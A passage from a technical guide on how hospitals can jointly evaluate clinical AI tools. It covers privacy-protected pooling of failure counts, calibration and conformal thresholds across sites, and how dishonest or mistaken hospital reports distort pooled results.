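Adding noise once widens the margin of error by only about 4%, while adding it at each hospital widens the margin by about 22%. With randomised response, the group would need roughly 4 million reviewed cases to bring the noise down to a fifth of the failure rate. Randomised response suits collecting data from millions of phones whose owners trust nobody with their answers. Hospitals already hold their own patients' records, so they have little reason to use it.

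Secure aggregation can give the precision of the second row without anyone seeing an exact count. Cormode and Markov describe how each site adds a small piece of noise before masking its number, chosen so that the pieces add up to noise with the right distribution. But colluding sites can subtract their own pieces. If three of the six hospitals did so, only half the noise variance would be left to protect the other hospitals' patients.

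Each further release from the same records weakens the guarantee. Stoddard and colleagues give the basic rule that two releases with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined parameter of ε₁ + ε₂. A detailed ROC curve therefore needs a lot of noise. The method in *DPAUC* adds noise to four counts at every cut-off, so with 100 cut-offs and a total ε of 1, each count gets an ε of only 1/400, and its noise would have a standard deviation of about 570 patients per site. Histograms of the scores, which the next section uses, need less noise for the same total ε.

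NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as relatively mature but says a lack of standards can make it hard to use. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025) is meant to help organisations assess claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody can be re-identified. A hospital should at least ask for the value of ε, whether that value covers all releases or just one, and what the protected unit is.

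### One patient or a whole hospital

The choice of whether to protect a single patient's summary or a hospital's whole result matters as much as ε. The noise above hides whether a particular patient's summary contained an error, but it does little to hide a hospital's result. If the coordinator published one noisy total with hospital F and another without it, the difference would average 6 failures, with a standard deviation of 2. Readers could still tell that F probably had far more than the one failure expected.

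The definition works for any unit, but the sensitivity changes.

| Protected unit | Most it can change the total | Noise at ε = 1 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with one summary | 1 | 1.4 |
| A patient with up to five summaries | 5 | 7.1 |
| A hospital whose count is capped at 10 | 10 | 14 |

Without a cap, the noise would have to be large enough to hide 4,000 failures, because a hospital that reviewed 4,000 cases could have that many. With a cap of 10, a hospital with more than 10 failures reports 10. This affects none of the six hospitals, but if F had found 30 failures, the total would be 20 too low. The hospitals have to choose the cap without looking at the data.

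Even with the cap, the noise is more than half of the total of 24. The noise and chance variation together have a standard deviation of 15, so the group could say little more than that the failure rate is probably below about 0.5%, which Hospital E could already say from its own records. Protecting whole hospitals becomes practical only in a larger group, because the noise stays the same while the total grows. Sixty similar hospitals would have about 240 failures. The noise of 14 would be slightly smaller than the chance variation of 15.5, and the two together would be about 9% of the total.

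*DPAUC* uses a narrower unit of protection. It protects only each record's label, such as whether a patient has a disease, and not the patient's presence in the data. This is often reasonable for a hospital's own patients, because people already know the hospital treats them. It would be a poor choice for a clinic where being a patient is itself sensitive.

For schools, the natural unit to protect is a student, and this reduces accuracy only a little if each student contributes one essay. Competing firms mostly want to hide their own results, and protecting a whole firm's results reduces accuracy much more. Three or four firms cannot publish a useful total with that protection, so they would have to rely on secure aggregation and a contract.

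### Minimum cell sizes

Many health agencies use a simpler rule that forbids publishing small counts. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) sets out the rule for researchers who use data from Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes. These researchers may publish a count of zero, but they may not publish any count from 1 to 10 or any figures from which a reader could derive such a count.

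The policy includes an example with 2,690 patients in five age groups. The oldest group has only 6 patients, and hiding that number alone doesn't conceal it because a reader can subtract the other four from the total. The researcher has to hide a second group as well or merge the two oldest groups into one of 100. CHHS's *Statistical Masking*, guidance from California's health agency, also suggests merging categories, for example by combining counties into regions. The rules of CCW, a US warehouse of Medicare data, also exclude medians, extremes and percentiles from samples of fewer than 50.

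The policy covers Medicare and Medicaid research data, so it would not automatically apply to the six hospitals' own reviews. If they adopted it anyway, it would hide the counts for A, B, C, D and F, which each have between 1 and 10 failures, and leave only E's zero and the total of 24. They also could not publish the rate with and without F, because comparing the two would reveal F's 6 failures. They could still publish combined figures for two groups, such as B and F with 11 failures in 2,900 cases (0.38%) and the other four with 13 in 7,100 (0.18%). These figures would show that the rate may vary between hospitals, but not that the problem is at F.

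Institutions can also round the counts they share. *Are there ethnic and religious variations in uptake of bowel cancer screening*, a study of 1.7 million people in Scotland, analysed exact numbers but rounded the published numerators and denominators to the nearest 5. Such rounding hardly matters when counts are in the thousands, but it can be misleading when failures are rare. D's 2 failures would become 0, and C's 3 would become 5.

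Minimum cell sizes and rounding are easy to explain and apply, but they don't guarantee a limit on what someone could learn by combining the figures with other information. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) compared releasing plain averages for small random groups of records with releasing differentially private labels. For most levels of protection, models trained on the private labels were at least as accurate as those trained on the averages. The experiments concerned training rather than counting, but they suggest that grouping data without adding noise is not an easy way to get more accuracy for the same privacy.

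### Hiding a hospital also hides its problems

A coordinator that sees only the total of 24 failures cannot tell that F is different or spot a suspicious report. If a hospital reported 0 failures instead of 6, the pooled rate would fall to 0.18%, and the coordinator would not know which hospital to ask.

This conflict is mild if the group only wants to protect patients. Each hospital can publish its count with noise of 1.4. If no patient appears at two hospitals, Stoddard and colleagues' rules allow all six noisy counts at a total ε of 1. F's published count would still be at least 3 about 97% of the time, compared with an expected count of one. The coordinator could add up the noisy counts without further loss of privacy.

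If the hospitals want to hide their own results, they need a way to measure the differences without showing who is different. One way is to compute the spread securely. Each hospital calculates yᵢ²/nᵢ from its failures yᵢ and cases nᵢ, and sends this along with the other two numbers in masked form. With p as the pooled rate, the three totals give Pearson's measure of how much the hospitals differ:

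(sum of yᵢ²/nᵢ − (sum of yᵢ)² / sum of nᵢ) / p

For the six hospitals this is (0.126 − 0.0576) / 0.0024 = 28.5, the same value as in the previous section. (Masking needs whole numbers, so each hospital would first multiply its figure by a million.) The coordinator would know that the hospitals differ more than chance can explain, but not that F is the reason. F could work that out by comparing its rate of 1.5% with the pooled rate.

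The exact spread also reveals something about the counts, especially when there are few sites, and adding noise to it works badly. If each hospital has at most 10 failures, one more failure at F can change the sum of yᵢ²/nᵢ by up to (10² − 9²) / 400 = 0.0475. At ε = 1, hiding one patient would require noise with a standard deviation of about 28 on the final measure, which is as large as the measure itself.

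The spread doesn't help detect false reports either. If F falsely reported no failures, the measure of spread would fall from 28.5 to 2, and the hospitals would seem unusually alike.

Coarse bands often work better. Each hospital determines whether its observed rate is below 0.5%, between 0.5% and 1%, or above 1%, and puts a 1 in the matching band and a 0 in the others. For the six hospitals, the totals from secure aggregation are 5, 0 and 1. One hospital can change only one of these totals, and only by 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 per band is enough to hide a whole hospital at ε = 1. That noise would still obscure the single hospital in the top band here, but it would make almost no difference in a network of 200 hospitals with 30 above 1%. The bands need to be wide because each failure moves the observed rate of a hospital with 400 cases by 0.25 percentage points.

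The six hospitals could more simply show the coordinator their exact counts in confidence and publish only a noisy total. Firms that will not do this could use secure aggregation and agree on a trigger, such as a spread that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. If the spread exceeded the trigger, every firm would have to show its count to an independent auditor. This would expose a firm in F's position if it had reported honestly. To catch a firm that had reported dishonestly, the group needs to audit the records themselves or check the masked reports, for example by splitting each report between two servers.

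## Calibrating risk scores and setting thresholds jointly

Counting failures works for tools whose output is either right or wrong, but many tools estimate a risk instead. If a tool puts a patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days at 20% and the patient does not return, the tool has not failed, because four in five such patients should not return. Hospitals can check these scores only across a group of patients, by comparing the number who returned with the number the scores predicted.

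Hospitals also have to decide at what score to act. Suppose nurses want to phone every discharged patient whose risk is at least 25%, so they phone everyone who scores 25% or more. At a hospital where a score of 20% means an actual risk of 30%, they will miss some of these patients. Similarly, Michigan and Emory needed very different cut-offs for Epic's sepsis model to catch the same share of cases.

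### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An analyst sorts the cases into bands by score and, in each band, compares the mean predicted risk e with the observed frequency o. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases n in each band out of N in total:

ECE = sum over bands of (n / N) × |o − e|

Say hospital A checks the readmission tool on 1,000 discharged patients.

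| Score | Patients | Mean predicted risk | Returned | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 600 | 5% | 24 | 4% | 1 point |
| 10% to 30% | 300 | 20% | 75 | 25% | 5 points |
| Above 30% | 100 | 50% | 40 | 40% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.1 percentage points. This calibration error would not be visible in the overall totals, because the scores predicted 140 returns and 139 patients returned.

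Part of the 3.1 points is due to chance. ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive, so even a perfectly calibrated tool would show an ECE of about 1.4 points with this many patients. Six hospitals of this size could reduce that to about 0.6 by adding up their counts, but averaging their six separate ECEs would leave it at about 1.4.

For tools that choose among several answers, researchers usually compute the ECE from the model's confidence in its top answer. The image-recognition experiments later in this section use that version.

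### Errors that cancel out

Adding up the counts can hide errors that cancel out across hospitals. Suppose hospitals B and C each have 500 patients with scores of about 20%. At B, 150 of them return (30%), perhaps because there is little home care nearby, and at C only 50 do (10%). Together, 200 of the 1,000 patients return, as predicted, so the pooled ECE is zero, even though the tool's scores are 10 percentage points too low at B and 10 points too high at C.

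If all sites use the same bands, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the case-weighted average of the sites' ECEs, so pooling can hide miscalibration but not create it. The coordinator should publish both the pooled and average ECEs, along with the ECE that chance alone would produce. Hospitals that want to keep their results private can multiply their ECE by their number of cases and send the product through secure aggregation. For B and C, dividing the total by their 1,000 cases would give an average of 10 points.

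### Adding up histograms

Cormode and Markov show that sites can compute most standard measures of a risk score from two histograms. The sites first agree on score buckets that each hold about the same number of cases. Each site then counts its positive cases (patients who had the outcome) and its negative cases in each bucket. Secure aggregation adds up the counts, and the coordinator works only with the totals.

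Suppose Hospital A's table has three uneven buckets. From the lowest scores to the highest, they contain 24, 75 and 40 patients who would return and 576, 225 and 60 who would not. If nurses phone everyone in the top bucket, 40 of their 100 calls go to patients who would return, so the precision is 40%. They reach 40 of the 139 patients who would return, so the recall is 29%. The accuracy is (40 + 576 + 225) / 1,000, or 84%. Recalibration uses the same counts to replace each score in the top bucket with the observed return rate of 40%.

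To get the AUC, the coordinator compares pairs of one positive and one negative case. Let pᵢ and nᵢ be the positive and negative cases in bucket i, and P and N their totals. Every positive case ranks above the negative cases in lower buckets. Within a bucket the order is unknown, so the formula counts half of the pairs:

AUC ≈ [sum over i of (pᵢ × negative cases in lower buckets + ½ pᵢnᵢ)] / (P × N)

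The estimate in this example is 0.77. The true value could be between 0.63 and 0.91, depending on the order of cases within the buckets, so three buckets are far too few. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, Cormode and Markov show that the error is at most 1/(2B) for B buckets, or 0.01 for 50 buckets. If the scores are spread smoothly, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/B² and is about 0.0001 with 100 buckets.

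The noise that protects privacy adds to these errors. The table gives Cormode and Markov's error rates without their constants, so it shows how quickly errors shrink rather than how large they are. M is the number of clients, ε is the privacy parameter, and h is the number of levels in the procedure that finds the bucket boundaries. With distributed noise, each client adds a small part of the noise before masking its figures, while with local noise each client adds enough to protect its own report.

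| Measure | Secure aggregation only | Distributed noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision and recall at a fixed cut-off | 0 | 1 / (εM) | 1 / (ε√M) |
| The same at any cut-off | 1 / B | 1 / (εM)^(2/3) | 1 / (ε^(2/3) × M^(1/3)) |
| AUC, for smooth scores | 1 / B² | (1/ε + 1/B) / M | h / (ε√M) |
| Calibration error left after recalibration | 1 / M^(1/3) | 1 / M^(1/3) | 1 / (ε^(1/2) × M^(1/4)) |

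Calibration improves most slowly as clients are added. Halving the calibration error takes 8 times as many clients with secure aggregation and 16 times as many with local noise. The factor of 8 comes from a trade-off in how wide to make the score buckets. If M cases are divided among B buckets, treating all scores in a bucket alike causes an error of about 1/B. Each bucket has only M/B cases, which causes a chance error of about √(B/M). The two errors are equal when B is the cube root of M, which is roughly 22 buckets for 10,000 cases. Each error is then about 1/M^(1/3), so halving it takes 8 times as many cases. Distributed noise makes little difference because it is smaller than the chance error.

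In tests on three public datasets of 600,000 to a million rows, Cormode and Markov got good accuracy under noise with 10,000 to 100,000 clients. Even with local noise, their AUC estimate was within 0.005 of the true value, close enough to detect a 0.01 improvement from a new model.

### Six hospitals are not six clients

Each client in these formulas holds one labelled example, as a phone might. For the six hospitals, M should be the total number of patients, because each hospital can add up its own records before it reports anything. Setting M to 6 would wrongly suggest that joint calibration is hopeless.

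Hospitals also need much less noise than phones do. If each hospital adds its own noise at ε = 1, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of 3.5, as with the failure counts. If all six hospitals had results like A's, the top bucket would hold 600 patients, 240 of whom returned. The noise would shift the observed frequency of 40% by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 2 points from chance.

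The result describes only this mix of hospitals, however, and a forecast for a seventh would need a random-effects model.

Cormode and Markov count it as a strength that their histograms do not depend on which client holds which case. For hospitals, this means that the pooled AUC, like the pooled ECE, can hide poor performance at individual sites. Suppose a tool gives all 100 patients at one hospital a score of 30% and all 100 at another a score of 10%, and those are exactly the shares who return. The tool is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, and the pooled AUC is 0.66. But the tool cannot rank patients within either hospital, so the AUC at each is 0.5. The pooled AUC is higher only because the scores differ between the hospitals.

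### Shared and local corrections

Once a network has found miscalibration, it can correct the scores. The simplest common method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a number T, called the temperature. For a yes-or-no risk, the raw output is the log-odds. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2, and with T = 1.5 this becomes 1.46, or 81%. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, which reduces overconfidence. The AUC does not change because the patients stay in the same order.

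One shared correction works if the tool is wrong in the same way everywhere, but it cannot fix the scores at both B and C, where the errors run in opposite directions. B needs a temperature of 1.64 to raise a 20% score to the correct 30%, while C needs 0.63 to lower it to 10%. If the coordinator averaged the two temperatures, the 20% score would become 23% at both hospitals.

A local correction fixes this if the hospital has enough data. At a small hospital, 8 returns among 20 patients scored at 20% could reflect a real difference or chance. The hospital can then use the partial pooling formula from the section on combining counts. If it treats the network's data as 80 extra cases with a 20% return rate, its corrected score is (8 + 16) / 100 = 24%, between its own 40% and the network's 20%.

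*FedCal* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines local corrections in another way, for models that sites train together. Each site trains a small neural network that turns the shared model's outputs into better probabilities without changing how the possible answers rank. The coordinator averages these networks into a global one. Two networks can do the same job with their internal units in different orders, so each site rearranges its units to match the global version before the averaging.

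The experiments used four sets of images, split among 20 simulated sites so that some sites had many more images of certain types. FedCal's ECE on data from all sites was on average 48% lower than that of the next best method that needed no shared test data. The advantage came mainly when the sites differed a lot, and simpler methods sometimes did slightly better when the differences were mild. In the hardest test, with 100 types of image, FedCal reduced the ECE from 31.8% to 10.7%, but ordinary temperature scaling on a shared sample reduced it to 4.8%. The experiments also confirmed that averaging temperatures can make calibration worse. On one very unevenly divided set of images, it raised the ECE from 12.5% to 13.3%.

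Chu, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning* that FedCal can reproduce the peculiarities of individual sites because it builds its global correction only from local ones. Their alternative, NUCFL, penalises miscalibration during training, more strongly at sites whose model is changing in the same direction as the global one. With 50 simulated sites and 100 types of image, the ECE was 10.5% without calibration, 8.8% with FedCal and 6.1% with NUCFL. Temperature scaling on five images from each site gave 8.2%, slightly better than FedCal.

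Hospitals that buy a finished tool can't use NUCFL, because they can't change how the vendor trains the tool. The result for the 250 shared images is more relevant to them. If the members of a network can agree to share a small labelled sample, or to add up their histograms, they may not need a method as elaborate as FedCal. However, none of these experiments used real institutions. A shared correction would also still leave B and C with opposite errors.

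### A joint threshold from past errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a cut-off, instead of correcting the probabilities. The tool can then give a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, called the coverage.

Suppose a tool reads chest X-rays and gives probabilities for three answers: normal, pneumonia and heart failure. For each past case, the hospital computes an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the correct answer. If the tool gave pneumonia 70% and the patient had pneumonia, the error score is 0.3.

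With nine past cases at one hospital, a new case's error score can have any of ten ranks. If the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each rank is equally likely, so the new score is no higher than the eighth smallest of the nine past scores with probability 8/10. A set that includes every answer with an error score up to that threshold therefore has 80% coverage even if the tool is bad, although a bad tool produces larger sets.

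Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues (2025), in *FedCF*, give the version for K sites with N cases in total. For a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the error score with rank

(N + K)(1 − α), rounded up

among all N scores. If no two scores are equal, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + K/(N + K).

The example below has three hospitals with nine cases each and a target of 80%.

| Hospital | Error scores |
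|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.13, 0.18, 0.22, 0.28, 0.36 |
| B | 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.24, 0.31, 0.39, 0.47, 0.58 |
| C | 0.11, 0.21, 0.33, 0.42, 0.51, 0.62, 0.73, 0.84, 0.93 |

The rank is (27 + 3) × 0.8 = 24, and the 24th smallest score is 0.62. The set for a new patient therefore includes every answer with a probability of at least 38%. If the tool gives normal 50%, pneumonia 40% and heart failure 10%, the set contains normal and pneumonia, and a doctor has to decide between them. The guaranteed coverage is between 80% and 90%. With six hospitals and 1,000 cases each, the upper limit would be 0.1 percentage points above the target.

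The coordinator can find this threshold without seeing any individual score. It proposes 0.5, and secure aggregation returns the number of scores at or below 0.5, which is 21. This is fewer than 24, so the coordinator tries 0.75, gets 25, and continues halving the interval. Alternatively, each site can send a compressed summary of its scores, which takes fewer rounds but slightly weakens the guarantee. With either method, a site that lies about its scores can shift the threshold, as the next section discusses.

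### One number from each site

*One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (2023) reduces the exchange to one round. Each hospital sends one quantile of its own scores, such as the eighth smallest of nine, and the coordinator takes a quantile of those. The hospitals above would send 0.28, 0.47 and 0.84, and the coordinator would choose the middle value, 0.47. If the three hospitals had the same distribution of scores, this choice would give 81% coverage on average. The follow-up, *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction* (2024), notes that with a single site the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

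The 2023 paper shows why averaging the sites' thresholds can go wrong. If each site had only one case, the averaged threshold would be the average error score, which typically covers far too few cases.

The table shows how many of the 27 old cases each threshold covers.

| Method | Threshold | A | B | C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint quantile | 0.62 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 24 of 27 |
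| Quantile of site quantiles | 0.47 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 21 of 27 |
| Average of site quantiles | 0.53 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 22 of 27 |
| Each hospital's own quantile | 0.28, 0.47, 0.84 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 24 of 27 |

### Right on average, wrong at one site

The joint quantile meets its 80% target overall, but it covers only two thirds of the cases at C, where the tool makes larger errors, and it gives patients at A needlessly large sets. The guarantee allows this because it assumes only partial exchangeability, meaning that a new patient comes from one of the sites, with a probability that depends on the site's number of past cases, and is exchangeable with that site's patients. The 80% coverage is therefore guaranteed only on average over patients from the whole network.

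Experiments also show that a joint threshold can meet its coverage target overall but miss it for some groups. In *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026) divided 5,000 images of ten types among five simulated sites and set a joint threshold for 90% coverage. Overall coverage was 90.2%, but coverage in four overlapping groups of images ranged from 85.6% to 93.6%.

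Taking a quantile of the sites' quantiles can miss the coverage target even on average. Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity*, tested this method on nine datasets with 11 simulated sites that saw different kinds of cases. They measured coverage at one site and found that it fell short of the 90% target on eight of the nine datasets, dropping as low as 84.2%.

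A hospital could avoid these problems by setting its own threshold, as in the last row of the table, but its accuracy would then depend on how many cases it has. In Vejling and colleagues' tests, sites that relied on their own 100 cases typically ended up about 2.6 points above or below the target. This error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 1,000 cases would reduce it to less than one point. A joint threshold therefore helps small hospitals more, provided the method allows for differences between hospitals. Large hospitals gain little from it and may lose accuracy for their own patients.

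### Coverage for every group

Wen and colleagues' method, GC-FCP, is designed to give 90% coverage in every group that the network lists in advance. The groups could be patients over 80, patients with diabetes, and patients from one hospital, and a patient can belong to several. Each site sorts its cases by their exact combination of groups, so that nobody is counted twice, and sends a compressed summary of the error scores for each combination. The coordinator fits a number for each group and adds the numbers for a patient's groups to get that patient's threshold.

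Compression lowers the guaranteed coverage by up to sin(π/δ), where δ is a setting whose higher values keep more detail. The reduction is at most 12.5 percentage points for δ = 25 and 1.3 for δ = 250. At the finer setting, coverage in the four groups of images was between 90.2% and 90.6%. On images of nine types of tissue, coverage across five groups ranged from 88.3% to 93.7% with the joint threshold and from 89.8% to 91.3% with GC-FCP. With δ = 25, coverage in one group was only 85.3%, worse than with the joint threshold.

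The method cannot protect a group that nobody listed. It also has no formal privacy guarantee, because the summaries can reveal how many patients a hospital has in each combination of groups. If the only groups are the hospitals, it offers no real advantage over setting a separate threshold at each hospital. It is more useful for a group that is small at each hospital but large across the network.

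Srinivasan and colleagues' FedCF has the narrower aim of limiting the gap in coverage between demographic groups. It raises the threshold for particular answers until the gap is small enough. For K sites and a permitted gap of c, the network needs at least 2K/c cases of every combination of group and answer. Six hospitals that allow a gap of 5 percentage points would need 12 / 0.05 = 240 cases of each combination. The method suits a network because those cases can be spread across the hospitals.

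### Borrowing cases from similar patients

Two methods tried to adapt thresholds to each site. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) deals with outcomes that are more common at some sites than at others. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity*, Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2023) give each site its own prediction sets when the sites differ in broader ways.

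Vejling and colleagues' method, PFWCP, also gives each site its own threshold, by weighting other sites' cases by how closely they resemble its own. To weight C's cases for hospital B's threshold, the two hospitals jointly train a classifier to predict which hospital a patient came from. If the classifier gives a patient at C a probability g of being from B, that case gets the weight g / (1 − g), so patients at C who look more typical of B count for more.

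Uneven weights make a sample less informative. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If half of 100 cases have a weight of 1.8 and the other half 0.2, the effective size is 100² / 164, or about 61. PFWCP uses the effective size to allow for the extra uncertainty, which Vejling and colleagues say earlier weighting methods failed to do. Each site sends a weighted quantile to the coordinator, which combines them, giving more influence to sites with a larger effective sample.

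In their tests, PFWCP had average coverage between 90.3% and 92.0% on all nine datasets. Plassier and colleagues' method did nearly as well on most of them but fell to 85.2% on one. PFWCP's typical deviation from the target was also smaller than that of purely local thresholds on seven of the nine datasets.

An average over many repetitions can hide bad individual thresholds, so the researchers also set a stricter goal of having at least 90% of the thresholds each reach 90% coverage. PFWCP met this goal on seven datasets and came within five percentage points of it on the others. With the quantile of site quantiles, only 7.6% of the thresholds reached 90% coverage on one dataset.

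PFWCP's guarantee is only approximate, and it requires large samples and accurate weights. The sites also have to exchange new numbers for every new patient. A version that needs only a single exchange, done in advance, had coverage as low as 88.2%.

Reweighting also assumes that patients with the same recorded features have the same risk everywhere. This assumption would fail for the readmission tool if such patients return more often at B than at C because B's area has little home care. Reweighting C's patients cannot correct for a cause that is missing from the records, so B would have to rely on its own outcomes.

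### Sites with different models

The methods above mostly assume that every site runs the same model. Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity*, consider sites that differ in both their data and their models. They warn that a strong model with 100% coverage and a weak one with 90% average to a reassuring 95%. In their method, FedWQ-CP, each site sends its threshold and number of cases to a coordinator, which averages the thresholds, weighted by the number of cases at each site.

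They tested it on seven image datasets, including four medical ones, with three strong and three weak models and a coverage target of 95%. On tissue images, coverage was between 94.1% and 95.9% at all six sites. On blood cells, coverage exceeded the target, but the prediction sets averaged 3.1 answers, compared with 5.0 for the joint quantile. The quantile of site quantiles, which had covered too little in Vejling and colleagues' tests, covered too much here. On handwritten digits, its prediction sets averaged 9.6 of the ten possible answers. The label-shift method from 2023 covered only 40% of the digits.

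These results are weaker evidence for hospitals than they look. FedWQ-CP uses the kind of averaging that the 2023 one-shot paper rejected, although it weights the sites by size. Nguyen and colleagues call it a heuristic and offer no guarantee for finite samples. An error score of 0.5 can also mean different things for two models, so averaging their thresholds has no clear meaning. More importantly, they tested all six sites on the same set of images. A hospital needs to know the coverage for its own patients, and in the three-hospital example the average threshold covered only 5 of C's 9 cases.

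For each new patient, the method in *Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) finds the site with the highest share of similar patients among its past cases. It uses that site's model and error scores instead of averaging thresholds across models, and gives extra weight to the error scores of the most similar patients. A small hospital could therefore get an answer for a patient with a rare disease from a specialist centre's model. Unlike the joint quantile, the method doesn't require new patients to resemble the network's overall mix. Hore et al. prove limits on how far coverage can fall below the target.

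To find the right site, though, the network has to compare the new patient's details, slightly altered at random, with records at every hospital. This reveals more than sharing a threshold does. Like PFWCP, the method also assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk at every hospital, so it could send a patient at B to C's model and understate the risk of readmission.

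## How far one dishonest participant can move the result

All the joint figures so far assume that the hospitals report honestly, and a hospital may have reasons not to. A high failure rate could damage its reputation or help a patient's lawyer argue that it knew the tool was dangerous. A hospital that gets a discount from the vendor may want the tool to look safe. A hospital that hopes to escape its contract may want it to look bad, and so may a firm whose rivals depend on the tool more. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) also mentions corporate sabotage and publicity stunts.

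False figures can also come from honest mistakes. Computer scientists call participants that send wrong data "Byzantine", and *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes negligence under the term as well as deliberate manipulation. If Hospital A reports 40,000 cases instead of 4,000, the joint rate is equally wrong whether the hospital meant to deceive or someone typed an extra zero. But an honest hospital will correct the figure when the coordinator asks about it, while a dishonest one will confirm it and may have chosen it after studying the coordinator's checks.

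### False counts and false volumes

If A hides its 8 failures, the pooled rate falls from 0.24% to 0.16%. A site that reports its volume correctly can move the pooled rate by its share of the cases times the gap between its reported and true rates. For A, that is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 percentage points.

If A instead reports its 8 failures but claims 40,000 cases, the rate falls to 24 / 46,000, or 0.05%. Inflating the case count does more harm than hiding failures because a hospital can hide only the failures it has but can invent any number of cases. Even E, with 600 cases and no failures, could bring the rate down to 0.05% by claiming 36,600 cases.

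Either lie would change the outcome of the dispute with the vendor. With honest data, the interval is 0.15% to 0.36%, entirely above the promised limit of 0.1%. If A hides its failures, the interval becomes 0.09% to 0.26%, so the hospitals can no longer show that the vendor broke its promise. If A reports a false volume, the interval becomes 0.03% to 0.08%, which would seem to prove that the vendor kept its promise.

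A site that wants to raise the estimated failure rate would do better to report a false count. Site A could push the rate to 1.16% by reporting 100 failures, though the coordinator could then ask to see the 100 faulty summaries.

Joint training has the same weakness. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that the coordinator usually weights each site's model by the number of cases the site declares, and cannot effectively check that number. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had one simulated site report three times as much data as it had, with ten sites taking part in each round. On a standard set of images, the joint model's accuracy fell by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the training method. Their remedy estimates how much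 data a site really has from how its model changes during training, so it does not work when sites send only counts.

The six hospitals can use a simpler check, comparing each hospital's claim with the vendor's logs. If the logs show that the tool wrote 20,000 summaries at A in the quarter, A cannot have reviewed 40,000. But a claim of 16,000 would pass and still lower the rate to 0.11%. Weighting each hospital by the number of summaries the tool wrote there is safer. This gave a rate of 0.42% in the section on combining counts, and A could lower it only to 0.38%, whether it hid its failures or invented cases. The group would then rely on the vendor for the volumes, and the vendor has its own interest in the result.

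### Medians, trimming and caps

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) warns that a single faulty machine can skew an ordinary average by any amount. Two common alternatives are the median (the middle value) and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. A third option is to cap each site's weight. With a cap of 25%, sites A and B would each count as 1,750 cases at their reported rates.

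| Method | Honest reports | A hides its failures | A claims 40,000 cases | F honestly finds 12 failures, not 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-weighted rate | 0.24% | 0.16% | 0.05% | 0.30% |
| Weights capped at 25% | 0.26% | 0.21% | 0.21% | 0.34% |
| Plain average of site rates | 0.38% | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.63% |
| Trimmed mean of site rates | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Median of site rates | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

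The cap removes most of the advantage of reporting a false volume. The median does not move when A lies, but it would fall to 0.10% if B also hid its failures, and to zero if C did too. Two dishonest participants are enough to halve the median because E's honestly reported rate is already zero.

The median is also a poor summary of rare failures. Suppose 200 hospitals each review 200 cases, and the tool fails 0.24% of the time at all of them. About 62% of the hospitals will find no failures, so the median rate will be zero even if every hospital reports honestly. Trimming also underestimates the rate, though by less, because it drops hospitals with several failures from the top and hospitals with none from the bottom.

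### An honest hospital with a bad result

The last column of the table shows the main drawback of these defences. The median is 0.20% whether F's failure rate is 1.5%, 3% or 50%, so a real problem at an honest hospital affects it no more than a false report does. No defence that uses only the six reported rates can avoid this. If a false report of 1.5% from F cannot change the result, a true report of 1.5% cannot change it either, because the coordinator receives the same number in both cases.

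The same problem arises in joint training, where dishonest updates become harder to distinguish from honest ones as honest sites become more different from each other (*ProDiGy*, 2025). *LEAN* (2026) says that the median, the trimmed mean and similar rules are brittle when honest sites differ, and calls this a critical weakness. It avoids having to tell honest sites from dishonest ones by assuming that all participants are honest.

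Averaging the sites in small random groups before applying the median is a partial remedy, because honest differences partly cancel out. But *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that such steps can reduce the number of liars a rule can withstand. If the six hospitals formed three pairs, two liars in different pairs would contaminate two of the three averages.

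To find out whether F is lying, mistaken or unlucky in its records, the coordinator needs evidence beyond the rates:

- **The faulty summaries themselves.** F can show its six failures to clinicians from another hospital, with the names removed.
- **The shared test cases.** If F's reviewers flag many summaries that the expert panel judged sound, F is probably counting too strictly.
- **A cause that predicts something elsewhere.** If F blames scanned paper, the tool should also fail more often on scanned paper at the other hospitals.

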